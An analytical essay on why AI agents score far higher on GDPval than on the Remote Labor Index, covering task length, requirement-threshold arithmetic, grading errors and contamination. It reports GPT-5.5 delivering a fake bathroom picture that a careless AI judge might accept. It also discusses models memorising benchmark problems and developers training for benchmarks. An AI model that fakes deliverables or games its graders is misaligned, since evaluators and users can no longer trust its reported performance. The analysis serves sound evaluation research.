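The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours, and the median public GDPval task takes five. On METR's software tasks, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the length doubles. If GPT-5's odds on GDPval fell at that rate, its score would drop from 39% to about 24% on tasks of 11.5 hours. The same calculation with average lengths (28.9 hours for the Remote Labor Index and 6.7 for GDPval) gives about 16%. Both estimates are far above the 1.7% GPT-5 scored on the Remote Labor Index.

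Even these figures probably exaggerate the effect of length, because success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and found that they took people a long time because they involved many small details. The number of details may affect an agent's success more than the hours a person needs.

### Specification

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, attributed the contrast mainly to the instructions, describing GDPval's tasks as highly detailed and the freelance briefs as underspecified. It also said that models came close to parity only with multiple attempts and time for human review.

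The evidence doesn't support this account of the two tests. Mazeika and colleagues kept a project only if the brief and files contained everything a person would need. On GDPval, each model attempted a task three times, but graders' verdicts on all three attempts counted. Patwardhan and colleagues let GPT-5 submit the best of four attempts only in a separate experiment, and they used review time to calculate costs, not scores.

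The newsletter's point about style has some merit, though. GDPval prompts often tell the model where to find data and how to format the result, while the freelance briefs stay close to the client's own words. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed such guidance. But missing guidance doesn't explain failures such as an agent delivering an eight-second video when the brief asks for eight minutes.

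Missing context better explains the gap between GDPval and tests such as GDPx or Epoch AI's, where an agent has to work out which facts and conventions matter.

### The bar for success

GDPval's stated standard is stricter than the Remote Labor Index's. In GDPval, a deliverable loses if the grader prefers the expert's, even if it is good enough to use. If GDPval had counted every usable deliverable, GPT-5 would have scored about 82%, and the gap between the two evaluations would have been wider.

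But a project with many parts can fail in many more ways than an email. Suppose a deliverable has n requirements, the model meets each one with probability p, and success on one requirement does not affect the others:

chance of meeting all requirements = pⁿ

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
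| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If a job must meet all ten of its requirements to be accepted, a model that improves from 65% to 80% on each one raises its acceptance rate by only nine percentage points. An improvement from 80% to 95% raises it by 49 points. Acceptance can therefore stay near zero through several generations of models and then climb quickly, even if the models improve steadily.

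The history of the Remote Labor Index fits this pattern. If every project had ten requirements, the record scores of 2.5%, 4.17%, 15.8% and 41.3% would mean that the best models met 69%, 73%, 83% and 92% of them. Success on each requirement would have risen by only a third while the score rose more than sixteenfold. Ten is arbitrary, and nobody has counted the requirements in these projects. Still, Mazeika and colleagues did find progress below the threshold in 2025, as newer models generally won more of the direct comparisons between agents even though almost all of their work was unacceptable.

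### Where the formula goes wrong

Requirements are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands the brief or delivers a corrupt file fails most of them, while one that picks the right method may meet them all. Successes therefore cluster in certain projects, and more projects pass than the formula predicts. On the Near-Term tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex had an average score of 64.7%. If each task had ten requirements, the formula would predict full marks on about 1.3% of tasks, but the agent earned full marks on 38.1%. The comparison is rough because partial credit there can measure how close a result is to the target rather than how many requirements it meets.

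Epoch AI's test had almost the same average, 65%, but its staff would not have accepted any of the 11 tasks as submitted. With ten independent requirements per task, the chance of 11 failures would be about 86%, so the result fits the formula. The result would also fit if the models met the easy requirements and kept failing the hard ones, which Hong and colleagues consider possible.

One weak skill can make a model fail most tasks that require it. If a model meets nine requirements 99% of the time and the tenth 20% of the time, its average is 91%, but it will meet all ten only 18% of the time. If it had a 91% chance on each, it would meet all ten 39% of the time. An average over many abilities can hide such a weakness. The Windfall Trust notes that GPT-5 scored 57% on the Center for AI Safety's broad test of cognitive abilities, which appeared at about the same time as its 1.7% score on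 freelance projects.

An agent that checks its own work can also do better than the formula predicts. Suppose it notices every failed requirement and retries each one once, with the same 65% chance of success. It then meets each requirement 88% of the time, and all ten 27% of the time instead of 1.3%. Real agents miss many of their own mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The example shows why the critic agent that the Center for AI Safety added in 2026 could have had a large effect on models that were already fairly good.

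### Set-ups and graders

Differences in elicitation probably explain only a small part of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. A better prompt raised GPT-5's GDPval score by five points, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 4% on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects even with better tools and a longer time limit. The strongest evidence is that GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% of those projects with the much better set-up of July 2026.

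Grading errors could slightly narrow the gap between GPT-5's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GPT-4o scored 12.5% on GDPval, so graders can't have mistakenly preferred weak work more often than that. If they chose wrongly one time in eight, whichever side had the better work, GPT-5's true rate would be about 35% instead of 39%. On the Remote Labor Index, the audit of rejected work is consistent with up to 14 wrongly rejected deliverables, which would raise GPT-5's completion rate to 7.5%.

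The best-supported explanation for the contrast between the autumn 2025 figures is therefore the work itself, particularly the number of visual and technical details that must be right at the same time. Task length could also contribute, and set-ups and grading errors could each account for a few points.

### Did developers train their models for the benchmarks?

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores suggest a larger economic effect than AI has had. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people. They are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models to do well on a particular benchmark.

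OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified during training. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, is also worried about memorization. It raised the share of hidden tests in its general index from 20% to 45% within a few versions in September 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report. Claude Fable 5.1 had led GPT-6 Astra on the index by 66 points to 61, but a week and two revisions later, both had 53. Artificial Analysis also removed one test and added others, so the change in scores doesn't show how much either model had memorized.

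Training on the test can't explain the 2025 contrast, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked first on GDPval, before OpenAI published the test. Anthropic may well have trained the model to produce good office documents, but that would be a real improvement in office work.

A model that had never seen SWE-bench's tests could also have had the same gap, because the tests don't check most of what maintainers look for.

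### Similar rankings at different levels

Models have often ranked in a similar order on benchmarks and on real work, which suggests that companies don't differ greatly in how much they train for benchmarks. If they did, models that lead on benchmarks should often fall behind on real work. For example, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on the Artificial Analysis index and on Epoch AI's staff tasks, and only seven projects separated them on the Remote Labor Index.

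Their successors also rank similarly across evaluations but score at different levels. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also leads the Remote Labor Index, but with 41.3%. Hong found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, still did not meet the institute's standard for employees.

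A stricter threshold would produce this pattern, because it lowers every model's score and mostly preserves the order. Similarly, the Center for AI Safety's AI judge ranked the models almost correctly even though its acceptance rates were much too high. But similar rankings don't rule out training for benchmarks, because the order would also stay the same if all companies did it to the same extent.

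There are exceptions. The Decoder pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro scored below older models on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5 and also ranked above it on Agent Arena, which is based on many long tasks, according to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*. But the two were almost level on Agents' Last Exam.

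Some rankings depend on how testers count refusals. Anthropic's safety filters stopped Fable 5 from answering certain questions, and testers could let Claude Opus 4.8 answer in its place. With this fallback, Fable 5 came second on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 93.18%. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Its average across the full test suite run by the company Vals AI hardly changed (75.14% against 74.92%).

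### Scores in model launches

OpenAI now cites tests of professional work when it releases a model, which gives it a reason to train for them. Its recent figures, such as the November results that IBTimes UK reported, compare models only with each other, so they no longer show how close a model's work comes to a professional's.

The same problem affects Claude Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that the model scored 1,861 on GDPval-AA v2. That is about 100 points above Fable 5, so Opus 5 should win about 64% of head-to-head comparisons between the two.

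Developers had little reason to advertise their scores on the Remote Labor Index when every model failed it, but they have more reason to advertise a score of 41.3%. A developer could train a model for the index without seeing the test, by using similar projects. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 per past project, so 10,000 similar projects would cost about $410,000, not counting the work of checking them. A model trained on them might become better at freelance work, but its score would be misleading if people took it as a sign of equal progress on work that the index leaves out.

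Keeping tasks private helps prevent a model from learning the answers. The Remote Labor Index has the strongest protection, with 230 of its 240 projects private, and APEX-Agents has the weakest, with all 480 tasks public. GDPval is in between, with 220 public tasks and 1,100 private ones. OpenAI could measure the effect of exposure by comparing a model's scores on the two sets.

Even private tasks can leak. Agents tested on the Remote Labor Index can use the web, and parts of some professionals' deliverables are online. Mazeika and colleagues block those websites, but Brand and Burnham note that archives and other sites may hold copies. To run most leading models, testers also have to send the briefs and files to the developers' servers, so they depend on the developers not to train on them.

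Human judges protect against models that learn to satisfy a flawed scoring rule. An AI judge that never opened the 3D file could have accepted GPT-5.5's fake picture of a bathroom. A model trained on such a judge's scores would probably produce more fakes.

Human judgement also takes a lot of time. Three evaluators each spending 11.4 minutes on each of 240 projects need about 137 hours in total per model. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons take more than an hour each, or roughly 2,000 hours per model. The time required gives developers a practical reason to switch to AI judges just as the scores become more important to their marketing.

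### Epoch AI's verdict and the results since

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents and concluded that agents with higher scores would be more useful, but mainly as assistants on separate tasks rather than as replacements for people in entire jobs. They compared the three tests to SWE-bench Verified, which also covers a small part of a profession, and thought the tests' names overstated what they cover. The Remote Labor Index covers only a small part of remote work, and GDPval leaves out many sources of GDP.

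They expected the Remote Labor Index to take the longest of the three to reach its ceiling. It still has much further to go than GDPval, but its best score rose from about 4% to 41.3% in nine months. The February score was not a sign that automation of such projects was many years away. This is probably because of the threshold arithmetic, since a model that already does most of each project well can still score only 4%.

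Their main conclusion has held up better. In November 2026, the newest models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Epoch AI produced both the conclusion and this evidence for it, and Burnham worked on both the review and the October test. GDPx, from a different organisation, also supports the conclusion, with a best score of 12% when agents had to find the context themselves.

Brand and Burnham predicted that workers would spend more of their time checking, but this may not hold everywhere. At the software company that set out to double its output, AI took over much of the checking.

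The link between benchmark scores and usefulness is harder to confirm. Hong and colleagues expect AI to reach the required standard on one task after another, as it already has on Epoch AI's charting task. But the main studies of freelance contracts and published software end too early to show the effect of the latest models.
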